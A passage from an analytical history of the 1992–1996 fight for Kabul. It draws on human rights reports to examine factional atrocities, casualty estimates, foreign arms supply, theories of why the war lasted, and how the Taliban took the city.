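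Najibullah's fall gave the factions the best possible opportunity to attack their rivals. Under Pischedda's theory, we would expect Hekmatyar to turn on Sayyaf, whose party was smaller than his and also recruited Pashtuns. The two parties did exchange fire, but Hekmatyar fought mainly against Massoud and Dostum, and Sayyaf mainly against Mazari. Defeating Sayyaf would have brought Hekmatyar more Pashtun recruits but not control of Kabul, which Massoud held.

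Pischedda's theory is about rebels who still have a government to overthrow, so this does not refute it. In such a war, absorbing a rival is a step towards defeating the state. Once the state has fallen, a party can try to seize the capital directly, and its most important enemy is whoever stands in the way. The theory therefore explains little about how the parties in Kabul chose their enemies, since they were fighting over a state they had already defeated.

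This explanation fits the Hazara highlands of the 1980s much better. In *At the sources of factionalism and civil war in Hazarajat*, Ibrahimi (2009) describes how several mujahideen organisations controlled most of the region after local revolts drove out the communist government in 1979. They fought one another for most of the decade, with no government army nearby to restrain them. None could win, and by the late 1980s their leaders were losing control of their commanders and the support of the villagers. This exhaustion contributed greatly to the merger that created Wahdat in 1989.

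The merger was also partly forced. The larger organisations pressed the smaller ones to join, and some commanders refused even after their leaders had agreed. In Jaghori district, the military chief of a group called Nahzat kept his own force until 1993, when former Nasr fighters crushed it in Wahdat's name. By then Wahdat, Mazari's party, had few Hazara competitors left and could send its men to fight the parties of other ethnic groups in Kabul.

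The Pashtun parties never merged in this way. Hekmatyar and Sayyaf were still competing for the same recruits in February 1995. That month the Taliban, who were also mainly Pashtun, drove Hekmatyar from the edge of Kabul before turning on Massoud.

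## How the fighting destroyed Kabul

Most of Kabul's residents were still at home when the mujahideen began fighting over the city in April 1992. A battalion commander in Shura-e Nazar, Massoud's network, recalled that at first "there were no empty houses" in the districts where the two sides were exchanging fire. He was speaking to researchers for the Afghanistan Justice Project's *Casting Shadows* (2005), an inquiry into war crimes in Afghanistan since 1978. The other main investigation, Human Rights Watch's *Blood-Stained Hands*, came out the same year and covers only the first twelve months after Najibullah's fall. Together, the reports describe who did what in fairly close detail but provide much less information about how many people died.

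### West Kabul, from May 1992

Ittihad and Wahdat began skirmishing in the west of the city in May and were fighting pitched battles by early June. Each wanted to push the other out of particular neighbourhoods and public buildings. Their fighters took up positions in people's houses and fired on each other with rifles and rockets. Human Rights Watch observes that the battles became increasingly meaningless as the disputed buildings turned to rubble.

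Both parties also seized civilians. They set up checkpoints and demanded identity papers, which stated the bearer's ethnic group. Ittihad took Hazaras, and Wahdat took Pashtuns, Tajiks and other non-Hazaras. They kept many of these people in shipping containers and held them for ransom, exchange or forced labour. Human Rights Watch (1993) estimated that the two parties had detained and tortured as many as 1,000 people before a ceasefire took hold in June. Commanders from other parties arranged large prisoner exchanges, but these collapsed when each side saw that the other had tortured some of its people.

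Afghan aid workers later published details of 671 abductions and disappearances, mostly in west Kabul in 1992–93. One of them said families had reported more than 1,000 people missing in the first year. Human Rights Watch infers that the two parties killed thousands of detainees. A toll that high is possible, since many families were afraid to report a disappearance, but it is well above the number of cases anyone documented.

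The leaders knew about the abductions. Mazari and his deputy, Karim Khalili, told reporters in June 1992 that they were holding Pashtun civilians, and Mazari justified this by saying Ittihad had seized Hazaras first. When a journalist asked Sayyaf about Ittihad's abductions, Sayyaf did not deny them but accused Wahdat of being an agent of Iran.

Other parties were soon involved. In May or June, ten civilians from Unchi Baghbanan, an ethnically mixed neighbourhood, went to ask the Shia commanders for a local ceasefire. According to testimony collected by the Afghanistan Justice Project, troops from Wahdat and from Mohseni's Harakat detained the delegation and killed all but one member. About 500 Pashtun and Tajik families then fled the area.

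After Wahdat attacked Jamiat in July, Massoud's gunners shelled west Kabul from two peaks in the middle of the city, Television Mountain and Mamorine. A hospital worker told Human Rights Watch that the gunners fired at anything that moved on one of the main streets below. A former Shura-e Nazar official confirmed that Jamiat's troops regularly fired rockets and artillery into civilian areas from Mamorine. His account is strong evidence because he was describing his own side.

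### The bombardment of August 1992

Hezb-e Islami had been shelling Kabul from the south since the spring. In August it bombarded every district that another party held, nearly the whole city. Jamilurrahman Kamgar, a resident, recorded in his diary nearly 150 rockets on 2 August and nearly a thousand on 11 August, at least 250 of them at the airport. Shells hit the presidential palace, the headquarters of the Red Cross and at least two of its hospitals, and badly damaged the water and electricity networks. On 13 August one Red Cross hospital had 353 patients for its 300 beds, and 38 wounded people had died before anyone could treat them.

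Human Rights Watch estimates that Hezb-e Islami's August attack killed between 1,800 and 2,500 people. On 13 August, cluster bombs killed more than 80 people in the Deh Afghanan district, and Rabbani blamed Hekmatyar. Massoud's forces responded by bombing and shelling districts in the south of the city. According to press reports compiled by the Afghanistan Justice Project, this killed more than 100 people, most of them civilians.

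The ceasefire at the end of August stopped the bombardment, but Kabul remained unsafe to live in. In November, Hekmatyar's forces and guerrillas from some other parties barricaded the power station at Sarobi, east of the city, and cut off the capital's electricity and the water supply that depended on it. They also reportedly stopped food convoys. On 23 November the minister of food said the city's food and fuel depots were empty, as Human Rights Watch noted at the time.

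### Afshar, February 1993

Heavy fighting resumed in the week of 19 January 1993. Human Rights Watch at first blamed Hezb-e Islami, but later gave an account close to Ermacora's, in which Jamiat attacked several Hezb-e Islami positions early that week and Hekmatyar's rockets followed soon afterwards.

Wahdat had by then sided with Hekmatyar, and its territory separated the government's districts in central Kabul from Ittihad's base at Paghman. Massoud and Sayyaf decided to attack Wahdat's headquarters, which stood next to Afshar, a mainly Hazara neighbourhood at the foot of a mountain. They wanted to capture Mazari and link their territories. Before the attack, the government's intelligence service, under Massoud's lieutenant Mohammad Qasim Fahim, paid several Harakat commanders to let the troops pass.

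Jamiat and Ittihad shelled the area for several days and advanced before dawn on 11 February. Jamiat's men took the ridge above Afshar without a fight. By two in the afternoon the attackers held Mazari's headquarters, and he had escaped on foot. Most of their shells and rockets had fallen on houses, and according to the Afghanistan Justice Project, none hit the headquarters building.

The worst abuses came after the battle, during a search of the neighbourhood. Ittihad's troops, and some of Jamiat's, separated Hazara men from their families, shot or stabbed some and took hundreds away. Ittihad's men raped women and girls, several of whom later described the attacks to the Afghanistan Justice Project. Ittihad's men also made prisoners bury the dead and load trucks with goods from their neighbours' houses. One man told Human Rights Watch that Ittihad then kept him for three years as a labourer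 at its posts in the hills.

The operation also uncovered crimes by Wahdat. An Ittihad soldier said his unit found women in the captured headquarters who reported that Wahdat's men had raped them. He said the unit also found the bodies of other prisoners and about 25 men whom torture had driven insane. He belonged to the attacking force, but former prisoners and officials also described torture in Wahdat's jails.

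On 12 February, Massoud called a meeting with Rabbani, Sayyaf and Fahim, where they ordered an end to the killing and looting. The Afghanistan Justice Project finds that most of the destruction of houses in Afshar happened after this meeting, when no enemy remained in the neighbourhood. Looters elsewhere in west Kabul tore out roof beams, windows and electric wiring, and probably ruined many houses that the shelling had spared.

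That summer, under pressure from Shia leaders, the government appointed a commission on Afshar so that it could pay compensation. Commission officials later told Human Rights Watch that they had recorded 70 to 80 people killed in the streets, about 800 arrests and some 5,000 looted houses. They said that 80 to 200 prisoners had come home after paying ransom, and that 700 to 750 never returned. These figures are consistent only if the number released was near the low end of its range. Nobody can check them, because the commission's papers were destroyed after the Taliban took Kabul.

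Despite the scale of the attack, Wahdat formed a new line at the edge of the next district and held most of west Kabul for another two years.

### The offensive of January 1994

On 1 January 1994, Dostum and Hekmatyar attacked the government together. Dostum had been Massoud's ally until then, so his troops already held positions inside Kabul. Massoud had largely controlled the skies over the city, but Dostum also had aircraft, so now both sides could bomb it.

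Some of the bloodiest battles took place around Microrayon, a district of apartment blocks built for government employees. A journalist called the fighting the worst since Najibullah's fall. At the end of June, Massoud drove Dostum's men from their strongholds in the city and captured hundreds. But Hezb-e Islami kept shelling from the south until the Taliban expelled it in February 1995. In March, Massoud's forces bombarded west Kabul and took it from Wahdat. They also executed and raped civilians there, according to the Afghanistan Justice Project, which cites the US State Department.

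### Why the war did so much damage

The factions fought street by street with weapons made for open country. The Afghanistan Justice Project calls the division of Najibullah's arsenal among the parties a key reason for the huge number of civilian deaths. For the campaign that began in 1994, it lists twelve artillery positions belonging to the government and its allies, and four more under Wahdat.

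Many of these weapons were too inaccurate to use in a city. Gunners could aim some of the parties' rocket launchers only in a general direction. Jamiat mounted helicopter rocket pods on tank turrets, with no means of sighting them. But poor equipment only partly explains the destruction. Hezb-e Islami also had Soviet D-30 howitzers, which are fairly precise, and BBC footage from May 1992 shows its gunners accurately hitting Jamiat's and Junbish's positions. Human Rights Watch concludes that in many other cases Hezb-e Islami's gunners either aimed at civilian areas or treated all of Kabul as a single target.

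The front lines hardly moved in August 1992, which supports the view that Hekmatyar was bombarding the city to force a political deal rather than to capture it. General Nabi Azimi, a former communist officer who worked with the new government, wrote that Hekmatyar wanted to turn the people of Kabul against Rabbani and Massoud. Azimi was on the opposing side, but John Jennings of the Associated Press, who visited Hezb-e Islami's positions, also thought the aim was to terrorise the population. The officers he met there insisted they were hitting military targets.

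Looting had different causes. A former Shura-e Nazar official said that Massoud gave one Jamiat commander money for his men's wages, but the commander kept it and the men lived by robbery. Punishing such a commander was risky because, as the Afghanistan Justice Project explains, a subordinate whose leader tried to weaken him might change sides and take his troops with him. This is one way the lack of a dominant faction probably made the war crueller, since a commander is harder to discipline when he has several possible patrons.

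Human Rights Watch holds the leaders more responsible. It found that each party had a working chain of command, and it calls many of the atrocities "avoidable, not unstoppable". For example, when a prisoner's relative appealed to Sayyaf, he ordered the man's release and the man was freed. Punishing a powerful commander is harder than freeing one prisoner, so weak discipline may explain some of the looting and kidnapping, but it cannot explain the bombardments. Former officers said that Massoud personally ordered air raids and long-range rocket fire, and Hekmatyar and his military council approved all of Hezb-e Islami's major offensives.

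### Did dividing the city make it easier to destroy?

In economic terms, a divided city is likely to suffer more than a city with one ruler, because a faction that holds only part of the city bears only part of the damage it causes. If a bombardment would bring a gain of *G* to whoever orders it and do damage of *D*, a ruler of the whole city, who would bear all the damage, would order it only if *G* > *D*, while a faction that bears a share *s* of the damage would order it whenever *G* > *sD*.

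If an attack gains a party 10 and does 40 in damage to the city, a party that owned the whole city would not attack. A party with a fifth of the city would lose only 8 and come out 2 ahead. But if five such parties all attack, the total damage is 200, and each party loses 40 to gain 10.

Some direct evidence from Kabul supports this reasoning. A photojournalist who visited the gunners on Television Mountain in 1992 told Human Rights Watch that they fired into the neighbourhoods below out of boredom but did not aim at the ministries, because "that'd be their own turf". Hezb-e Islami's behaviour also fits, since it held only the southern edge of the city and had its headquarters outside, and so had little of its own to lose in August 1992.

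The argument explains the other parties' conduct less well. Massoud and Rabbani claimed to govern all of Kabul and held most of its ministries, so they should have been the most reluctant to damage it, yet they bombed and shelled the west and south of the city for years. Hekmatyar also hoped to rule Kabul. If he thought he had an even chance, he should have counted half the damage as his own future loss, but he still shelled the presidential palace. In Afshar, troops wrecked a neighbourhood that their own side had just captured. The argument can explain this only if it applies to individual fighters, who kept the loot and had no stake in the houses. One prisoner saw Ittihad soldiers dividing up stolen goods, with two shares for the commander and one for the soldiers.

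More basically, the parties did not own most of what they were destroying. Residents owned the houses, and the parties got their money mainly from abroad and from the provinces. Even a leader who controlled every street would have lost little by shelling the city if he did not care about its residents.

Other cities also show that divided control is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of destruction. A single government bombed Herat in 1979. Junbish, Wahdat and Jamiat shared Mazar-e Sharif after 1992 without serious fighting until 1994. The Afghanistan Justice Project attributes this period of relative calm to the city's negotiated surrender and Dostum's overwhelming military superiority there. Dividing Kabul probably made it easier for the parties to shell one another's districts, but they did so mainly because they were fighting for control of the state and had heavy weapons.

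### Counting the dead

Nobody kept a record of deaths in Kabul during the war. Most estimates come from hospitals or from officials talking to reporters, and each covers only a short period.

| Period | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First week of June 1992 | 100 killed, 400 wounded | Health officials, to Agence France-Presse |
| August 1992 | 1,000–2,000 killed, 8,000–9,000 wounded | The Red Cross, in The New York Times |
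| August 1992 | 1,800–2,500 killed | Ermacora's interim report (1,800) and, apparently, former UN officials interviewed in 2003 |
| Summer 1992 | 500,000 people fled | The United Nations |
| 19 January to about 8 February 1993 | 800 killed, 3,500–4,000 injured | Medical staff, to reporters |
| 19 January to 12 February 1993 | About 5,000 killed, including fighters | One doctor at a Red Cross hospital |
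| February 1993, Afshar only | 70–80 killed in the streets, 700–750 missing | Officials of the government's commission, from memory |
| May 1993 | More than 700 killed | Human Rights Watch, which gives no source |
| January–June 1994 | 25,000 killed | One report in The New York Times |
| About three months to October 1994 | 2,000 killed | The Red Cross |

The August 1992 figures are the most reliable because several organisations made estimates and their results are close. The early 1993 figures are much less reliable. The doctor's figure of 5,000 is more than six times what medical staff had reported a few days before, though the staff warned that their count was too low because most families buried their dead without bringing them to a hospital. Human Rights Watch's figure of about 1,000 for the fighting up to 8 March is much closer to the staff's count than to the doctor's.

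The lowest estimates in the table up to May 1993 add up to about 3,400 dead or missing, and the highest to about 9,100. Any much larger total for the war therefore depends either on deaths that nobody counted or on the figure of 25,000 for the first half of 1994. That figure would mean an average of more than 4,000 deaths a month, about twice the toll of August 1992. This is possible, because the fighting was in the middle of the city and both sides had aircraft. But one newspaper report isn't enough to support such a large number, which may also include the wounded.

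Amnesty International's *Afghanistan*, published in 1995, says that artillery had killed tens of thousands of civilians across the country since April 1992, but does not explain how it reached this figure. Human Rights Watch reports "tens of thousands" for Kabul in the first year alone, but this includes civilians killed *and injured*, which the hospital figures make quite believable. It is easily misquoted as a figure for deaths alone. A precise total for 1992–1996 in an encyclopedia deserves suspicion unless the entry cites the count behind it.

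Some deaths would not appear in any count of shelling victims. Amnesty International describes a woman who went out to look for food during a lull in the fighting in 1994. Armed men held and raped her for three days, and by the time she got home her three children had died of cold.

There is even less information about the damage to buildings. Human Rights Watch reported that much of west Kabul was still in ruins in 2005, mostly because of the fighting of 1992–1996, and the Afghanistan Justice Project found Afshar largely flattened. Neither says how many houses were destroyed across the city.

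### Who was responsible?

Few people investigated the war while it was happening. No international human rights monitors were in the country, and the UN withdrew its foreign staff from Kabul in August 1992. Amnesty International relied mainly on refugees in Pakistan. The two larger investigations came about ten years later. Human Rights Watch conducted more than 150 interviews with residents, health workers, journalists, officials and former fighters, and compared them with news reports, Kamgar's diary and Azimi's memoirs. It withheld the names of most interviewees because they feared the commanders they described, many of whom were still powerful.

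Rape was especially hard to document. Human Rights Watch could not interview any victims from this period and relied on health workers, journalists and officials, who described rapes by Jamiat, Hezb-e Islami, Wahdat, Ittihad and Junbish. It says only that rape "may have been a chronic problem". The Afghanistan Justice Project, which did interview victims, writes that every mujahideen group fighting in Kabul used rape to punish communities it thought supported a rival. Its evidence is strongest for rapes by Ittihad in Afshar. It could not establish how common rape was during the clashes between Ittihad and Wahdat in June 1992.

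All the investigators agree that every major party committed war crimes, but they divide the blame differently. Human Rights Watch calls Hezb-e Islami's attacks the deadliest of the first year and attributes most of the 1993 casualties to Hekmatyar's forces. The Afghanistan Justice Project objects to blaming only Hezb-e Islami and says that Shura-e Nazar caused a "significant proportion" of the destruction, since it controlled the heights inside the city and much of Najibullah's air force.

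These judgements are compatible, because one concerns deaths in 1992 and 1993 and the other physical destruction over a longer period. Hezb-e Islami probably killed the most people in the first year, mainly because of August 1992. Whether it did so over the whole war is much less certain, as no one has counted each party's victims. The daily figures may also be skewed against Hekmatyar, because reporters in February 1993 were quoting hospitals in government-held districts that Hezb-e Islami was shelling. These hospitals would have seen fewer of the people whom Massoud's guns hit in the west and south.

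The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks by any side, whoever started the war. Massoud's former officials argue that he was defending the legitimate government against rebels, but that would not excuse the way his forces fought.

### Impunity

Amnesty International wrote in 1995 that it had found no case of a faction leader even reprimanding his men for abuses. Ten years later, the Afghanistan Justice Project knew of no leader who had properly punished anyone for abuses against civilians during these years.

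After the Taliban fell in 2001, many of the accused returned to power. By July 2005, Khalili was one of Afghanistan's two vice-presidents, Dostum had a senior post in the defence ministry, Sayyaf was advising President Hamid Karzai, and Fahim had been defence minister until the previous year. Human Rights Watch proposed a special court with a majority of foreign judges. American and senior UN officials had opposed investigating the past, arguing that it would endanger stability. Most Afghans apparently disagreed. In a 2004 survey of more than 4,000 people by the country's human rights commission, 76% said that bringing war criminals to justice would make the country more stable, and fewer than 8% said the opposite.

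The Afghan government executed one Ittihad commander, Abdullah Shah, in April 2004 for crimes that included some from the civil war. Shah had told investigators that Sayyaf was in direct contact with his senior commanders during every operation, and had offered to show them mass graves at Sayyaf's headquarters, so his execution removed a witness against more powerful men. Karzai signed the death warrant despite appeals from human rights groups, who said the trial had been unfair. According to the Afghanistan Justice Project, Karzai was apparently under pressure from Sayyaf.

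In July 2005 a London court convicted Faryadi Zardad, a Hezb-e Islami commander whose artillery had fired on Kabul, of torture and hostage-taking at his checkpoints. His conviction did not cover the shelling. Two years later the Afghan parliament, whose members included Sayyaf and Rabbani, passed an amnesty for the factions that had fought in the country's wars, but individual victims could still bring complaints. The 2016 peace deal also gave Hekmatyar immunity. In October 2025, after Massoud, Mazari, Rabbani and Fahim had died, the UN Human Rights Council created a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes in Afghanistan for future trials.

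## Why the war lasted, and how the Taliban ended it

Hekmatyar failed to break into Kabul in August 1992, and Massoud failed to push him out of rocket range. For the next two and a half years, neither could defeat the other. The stalemate did not lead to a settlement, even though losses in a war neither side can win often push both to settle. One reason was that foreign governments replaced what the losing parties used up. Weaker parties also joined forces against whoever was ahead, and several were each strong enough to wreck an agreement they disliked.

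### Who armed the factions after 1992

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop supplying weapons from January 1992, which left Afghanistan's neighbours and Saudi Arabia as the main patrons. The fullest account of what they supplied is Human Rights Watch's *Crisis of Impunity* (2001), based on two years of research in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Central Asia. Most of its witnesses asked for anonymity. The evidence is better for Iran and Russia than for Pakistan, because the northern supply routes were fewer and easier to watch.

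| Supplier | 1992 to late 1994 | Late 1994 to September 1996 | After September 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Hezb-e Islami: weapons and recruits | The Taliban: money, communications, repairs, volunteers | The Taliban: ammunition, fuel, military advisers |
| Saudi Arabia | Mostly Hezb-e Islami; $150 million to Rabbani's government in 1993–94 | The Taliban, from mid-1996: money and ammunition | The Taliban, officially until 1998, then through private donors |
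| Iran | Mostly Wahdat; also Junbish | Rabbani's government, from 1995: supplies flown to Kabul | Massoud and his allies: shells, rockets, mines, training |
| Uzbekistan | Dostum: political backing | Dostum: political backing | Secondary support for the Taliban's opponents, until at least 1998 |
| Russia | No clear evidence | Rabbani's government: mortars, ammunition and missiles | Massoud and his allies: transport of Iranian arms, aircraft maintenance, a few helicopters |

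Pakistan had backed Hekmatyar because he was a Pashtun but an Islamist rather than a nationalist. Its generals feared a movement for a Pashtun state that would take in Pakistani territory. They also wanted a friendly government in Kabul so the army could concentrate on the border with India. By 1993 Hekmatyar had not delivered one. Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister that year, was more interested in opening trade routes to Central Asia. In 1994 the United States came close to listing Pakistan as a supporter of terrorism, which would have cut off the foreign loans that paid for much of its budget. Pakistan ended its open military support for Hekmatyar that year.

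Saudi Arabia wanted to limit Iranian influence. Press reports put its aid to Afghan factions at $2 billion in 1991–93, with Hekmatyar as the main recipient. The true figure may be much lower, since $2 billion is about as much as the CIA's covert programme for the mujahideen, which Human Rights Watch puts at $2–3 billion, and Rubin reports that the Saudis suspended payments to Hekmatyar's party after the Gulf War. In 1993–94, after Massoud had criticised Iranian interference, the Saudis also gave $150 million to the government that Hekmatyar was besieging.

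Iran's diplomats helped bring together the northern alliance that took Kabul in April 1992. Over the next three years, Iran helped break up the alliance by supplying its members separately, above all Wahdat. Iran changed its policy in 1995, when the Taliban defeated Iran's Hazara clients in Kabul and then took Herat, near the Iranian border. From then on, Iran tried to reconcile the Taliban's enemies and sent supplies to Rabbani's government.

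The evidence on Russia and Uzbekistan is thinner. Human Rights Watch writes that Massoud began receiving Russian military aid some time after he lost Kabul, but it also cites Western observers who saw Russian and Bulgarian pilots unloading weapons at Bagram before then. The second account is more specific, but neither shows that Russia was an important supplier in the first years of the war. Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, wanted Dostum to hold the land along the Uzbek border, but it is unclear what aid he sent. Human Rights Watch found that the Central Asian governments mostly gave political support rather than weapons.

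The factions could also draw on old weapons stocks. In 1991 the CIA and Pakistan sent Hekmatyar large arms shipments for an attack on Najibullah that never took place. He used these weapons against Kabul from 1992 to 1995, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Complicity of Other Countries*. Even under a complete embargo from April 1992, he could have kept shelling for some time.

Foreign supplies prolonged the war by softening the effects of defeat. A party that lives off its own territory shrinks when it loses ground, and eventually has to make peace. Hekmatyar held no large city in August 1992, but he could still mount a huge bombardment. The patrons also had aims that no division of ministries in Kabul could satisfy, because Pakistan was competing with India, and Saudi Arabia with Iran. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham 2010) examined the goals of every state that intervened in a civil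 war after the Second World War, and found that wars lasted substantially longer when the intervening state had its own agenda. This effect was much larger than that of intervention in general. It may arise because states choose to intervene in wars that would have been long anyway, but the pattern fits Afghanistan well.

### Too many parties to satisfy

Shifting alliances, as well as foreign aid, kept weak parties in the war. Whenever one side got ahead, others had reason to join its enemies, as Christia's theory of alliances predicts. Wahdat helped save Hekmatyar from Massoud's offensive in January 1993, and a year later Dostum changed sides and gave Hekmatyar a second chance to take the capital. A losing party could reasonably expect that if it held out for a few more months, another party would need it as an ally.

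The number of parties also made it harder to negotiate an end to the war. *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham 2006) gives several reasons to expect this. It calls a party a veto player if a settlement needs its approval. With more veto players, fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone. If each party has a 70% chance of accepting a proposal, two parties will both accept it 49% of the time, but four will all accept it only 24% of the time. (This assumes they decide independently, and a good mediator would adjust the proposal.) Each party also has a reason to hold out, because the last to sign can demand the most. The parties could avoid some of these problems by negotiating as two blocs, but the blocs keep changing.

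Another of his reasons is that factions learn less from fighting about who would win than they would in a war between two sides. In a two-sided war, an attacker whose offensive fails learns that it is weaker than it thought. Hekmatyar learned from his failure in August 1992 only that he could not beat Massoud while Dostum was on Massoud's side. He learned little about what would happen if Dostum joined him instead, which he tried in January 1994.

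Cunningham tested the argument with monthly data on the parties to each civil war that began after the Second World War. His book chapter *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* (2012) counts a party as a veto player if it has its own preferences about the outcome, a cohesive organisation and enough military strength to continue the war alone. He found that wars with more veto players lasted substantially longer, and that individual rebel groups also fought for longer when others were fighting in the same war. He also found some evidence that stronger or more extreme veto players prolong wars further.

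The main result appears in Cunningham (2011), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration*. A civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. This does not mean that it lasts four times as long on average. Suppose that a war with two veto players has an 18% chance of ending in any given year, and a war with four has a 9% chance. Their chances of lasting thirteen years are

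0.82¹³ ≈ 8% and 0.91¹³ ≈ 29%.

The second war is nearly four times as likely to last that long, but its average length is only twice that of the first, about eleven years instead of five and a half.

Jamiat, Hezb-e Islami, Junbish and Wahdat all seem to meet Cunningham's definition of a veto player in 1992. Ittihad may not, since it usually fought beside Massoud. Junbish was not part of the Islamabad Accord and could continue the war alone, which helps explain why the accord failed.

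Cunningham's finding supports the claim about dominance less than it first appears to, because it concerns the number of parties able to keep fighting. Two equally strong parties have no dominant member, but only two parties can veto a settlement. If one strong party faces five weak ones that can survive in the mountains, there is a dominant party but six possible vetoes. In Kabul, many parties could keep fighting for the same reason that none was dominant. Long wars may also give parties time to split, although monthly data make it easier to see whether the splits came before or after the war became long.

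Cunningham also compared Rwanda, where two combatants negotiated early and signed an agreement in August 1993, with Burundi, where talks began after years of war and lasted a decade. Rwanda is an uncomfortable example of the benefits of having few veto players, because the genocide began eight months after the agreement.

### From Kandahar to Kabul, 1994–1996

The Taliban began in the south, where the war for the capital had left smaller commanders to do as they liked. In Kandahar, armed men murdered, raped and robbed residents and looted aid agencies' offices. Mullah Mohammad Omar, a former mujahideen fighter, ran a religious school in the nearby village of Singesar. He gathered students and disillusioned fighters who called themselves *taliban* ("students") and promised to restore order and enforce their interpretation of Islamic law. According to a story that became legend in the movement,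 they started early in 1994 by attacking the headquarters of a commander known for rape and murder.

In October 1994 the Taliban took the border town of Spin Boldak and an arms depot from Hezb-e Islami commanders. The depot is often said to have equipped their army, but the journalist Anthony Davis, whose research Human Rights Watch relies on heavily, pointed out that no outsider saw the capture or knew what was inside. The story of an enormous haul may have helped conceal deliveries from Pakistan.

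Two weeks later the Taliban freed a Pakistani trade convoy, with two Pakistani intelligence officers aboard, from commanders who were demanding tolls outside Kandahar. Large numbers of students from Pakistani religious schools then joined the Taliban to attack the city, most of them crossing the border by bus in full view of the guards. The Taliban took Kandahar with little trouble, because the local commander loyal to Rabbani ordered his men not to resist, and captured tanks, helicopters and MiG fighters.

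By December the Taliban were on the outskirts of Kabul. In February 1995 Hekmatyar, caught between them and Massoud, abandoned his base at Charasyab, leaving behind heavy rocket launchers and ammunition. Massoud was busy fighting Wahdat and apparently agreed to let the Taliban have the base. Mazari, under attack from Massoud, made his own deal with them, but many of his troops refused to honour it and fought the Taliban. The Taliban took Mazari prisoner and apparently killed him. Massoud then drove them out of Charasyab. Massoud and Mazari had each tried to use the Taliban against the other, so the habit of combining against the strongest party in Kabul helped a more dangerous enemy reach the city.

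The Taliban attacked Herat that spring against the advice of the ISI, which thought they were overreaching. Their 6,000 men ran short of ammunition and were defeated so badly that some analysts thought the movement was finished. In August government troops went on the offensive and met a much improved Taliban army. Taliban fighters in pickup trucks, many carrying anti-aircraft guns or rocket launchers, drove across open country around the government's positions and cut the roads behind them. The Taliban took Herat in early September, cutting Kabul's land route to Iran.

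Massoud repelled the Taliban's attacks on Kabul in the autumn of 1995. Hekmatyar agreed to join Rabbani's government in May 1996 and became prime minister in June, more than three years after the Islamabad Accord had given him the post. He had little left to contribute because the Taliban had captured most of his heavy weapons. Human Rights Watch adds that he joined only in name and continued to fight Massoud.

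The Taliban took Jalalabad on 11 September 1996. They turned towards Sarobi, the key to Kabul's eastern defences, and again moved around the government's flanks faster than it could retreat. They entered Kabul on 27 September. Most of Massoud's army escaped to the north.

### Why commanders joined them

Money was one reason the Taliban won. Buying commanders was common throughout the war, and the Taliban won over many former mujahideen, especially from Hezb-e Islami, with cash or other inducements. Davis noted rumours that the commander who gave up Kandahar had taken a massive bribe, and similar stories followed most of the Taliban's other victories. A source told Human Rights Watch that the chief Wahdat commander in Bamyan accepted $800,000 to withdraw in 1998. These accounts are not proof, and the losing commanders' enemies had good reason to spread such rumours.

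The Taliban could afford to pay partly because of money from the trucking trade. Trucking businesses in the Pakistani border towns of Quetta and Chaman had been losing money to the commanders who controlled the route through Kandahar. Most of the traders were Pashtuns, many from the same tribes as the Taliban, and they became some of the movement's main financial backers. Duties on their trucks became its largest official source of income. A World Bank study estimated that the Taliban earned $75 million from the smuggling trade with Pakistan in 1997. Local commanders could not earn as much from roadblocks, and they lost even that income once the Taliban cleared the road.

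Other recruits had lost their place in the old parties. The movement's core included commanders from the mainly Pashtun parties and former members of Khalq, the communist faction whose officers had joined Hekmatyar in 1992. By early 1995 Hekmatyar could no longer offer them much protection. The Taliban had a reputation for winning, and a commander who joined early would not have to fight them alone.

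In Christia's theory, others join the strongest side when its victory is certain. The Taliban were nowhere near certain victory in late 1994, but they could easily beat any single commander around Kandahar. For these commanders, the local balance of power probably mattered more than the contest in Kabul. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on choosing whichever level, local or national, fits the theory. Pischedda made the same complaint about Christia's account of Bosnia.

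### Why Pakistan succeeded with the Taliban and not with Hekmatyar

Christia argues that Pakistani support was the key to the Taliban's victory, and there is good evidence that this support was extensive. According to the journalist Ahmed Rashid, Bhutto's interior ministry set up an office that funded the Taliban, while other Pakistani agencies built them a telephone network, repaired Kandahar's airport and worked on their fighter jets. Pakistan also helped them get the pickup trucks that changed the war at Herat.

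It is less certain that Pakistani officers directed the campaigns of 1995 and 1996. Western military observers told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban's speed and coordination looked like the work of professional soldiers, and that these skills suddenly disappeared in August 1998, when Iran was threatening to invade and Pakistan had reason to withdraw its advisers. But the Taliban had other professional soldiers. Davis thought their artillery improved in 1995 because they had recruited officers from the old communist army. According to one newspaper report, the ISI's Afghan bureau had no direct military contact with the Taliban until after the fall of Kabul.

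In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Staniland objected more broadly that Pakistan's support alone cannot explain why the Taliban won, since Pakistan had backed Hekmatyar for years without success. A group must also be able to turn money and weapons into an effective army. Staniland stressed that the Taliban expanded quickly and remained fairly united even after defeats in the mid-1990s that might have caused splits or a coup.

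Christia's answer, which she gave about the origins of groups in general, was that a theory must take some things as given. She added that Staniland's own work does this with the social networks from which armed groups emerge. Leaving out the origins of groups would undermine her findings only if some other factor explained both how groups form and whom they later choose as allies, and Staniland had not named one. This is a good defence of her theory of alliances, but it does not help much to explain why the war for Kabul ended, because the winner was a new organisation whose strength her theory does not try to account for.

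Human Rights Watch's account supports Staniland. The organization says that Pakistan's aid to Hekmatyar could not make up for his party's "internal weaknesses". Most of the Taliban's leaders came from one province and had studied in the same network of religious schools, which may have helped them trust one another.

Still, the two cases differ in more than organisation. Hekmatyar went straight for the capital in 1992 and faced Massoud and Dostum together. The Taliban began in Kandahar, where nobody was strong, and reached Kabul after its defenders had been fighting one another for almost three years. They also inherited many of Hekmatyar's weapons and men. A less disciplined movement with the same timing and patron would quite possibly have done nearly as well.

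### The war after the fall of Kabul

The Taliban's victory ended the contest among the mujahideen for Kabul, but not the civil war. The Northern Alliance, whose members called it the United Front, fought on, and Rabbani kept Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations. Massoud's men remained close enough to fire rockets into Kabul until early 1999, and one attack on a crowded night market in September 1998 killed at least 65 people.

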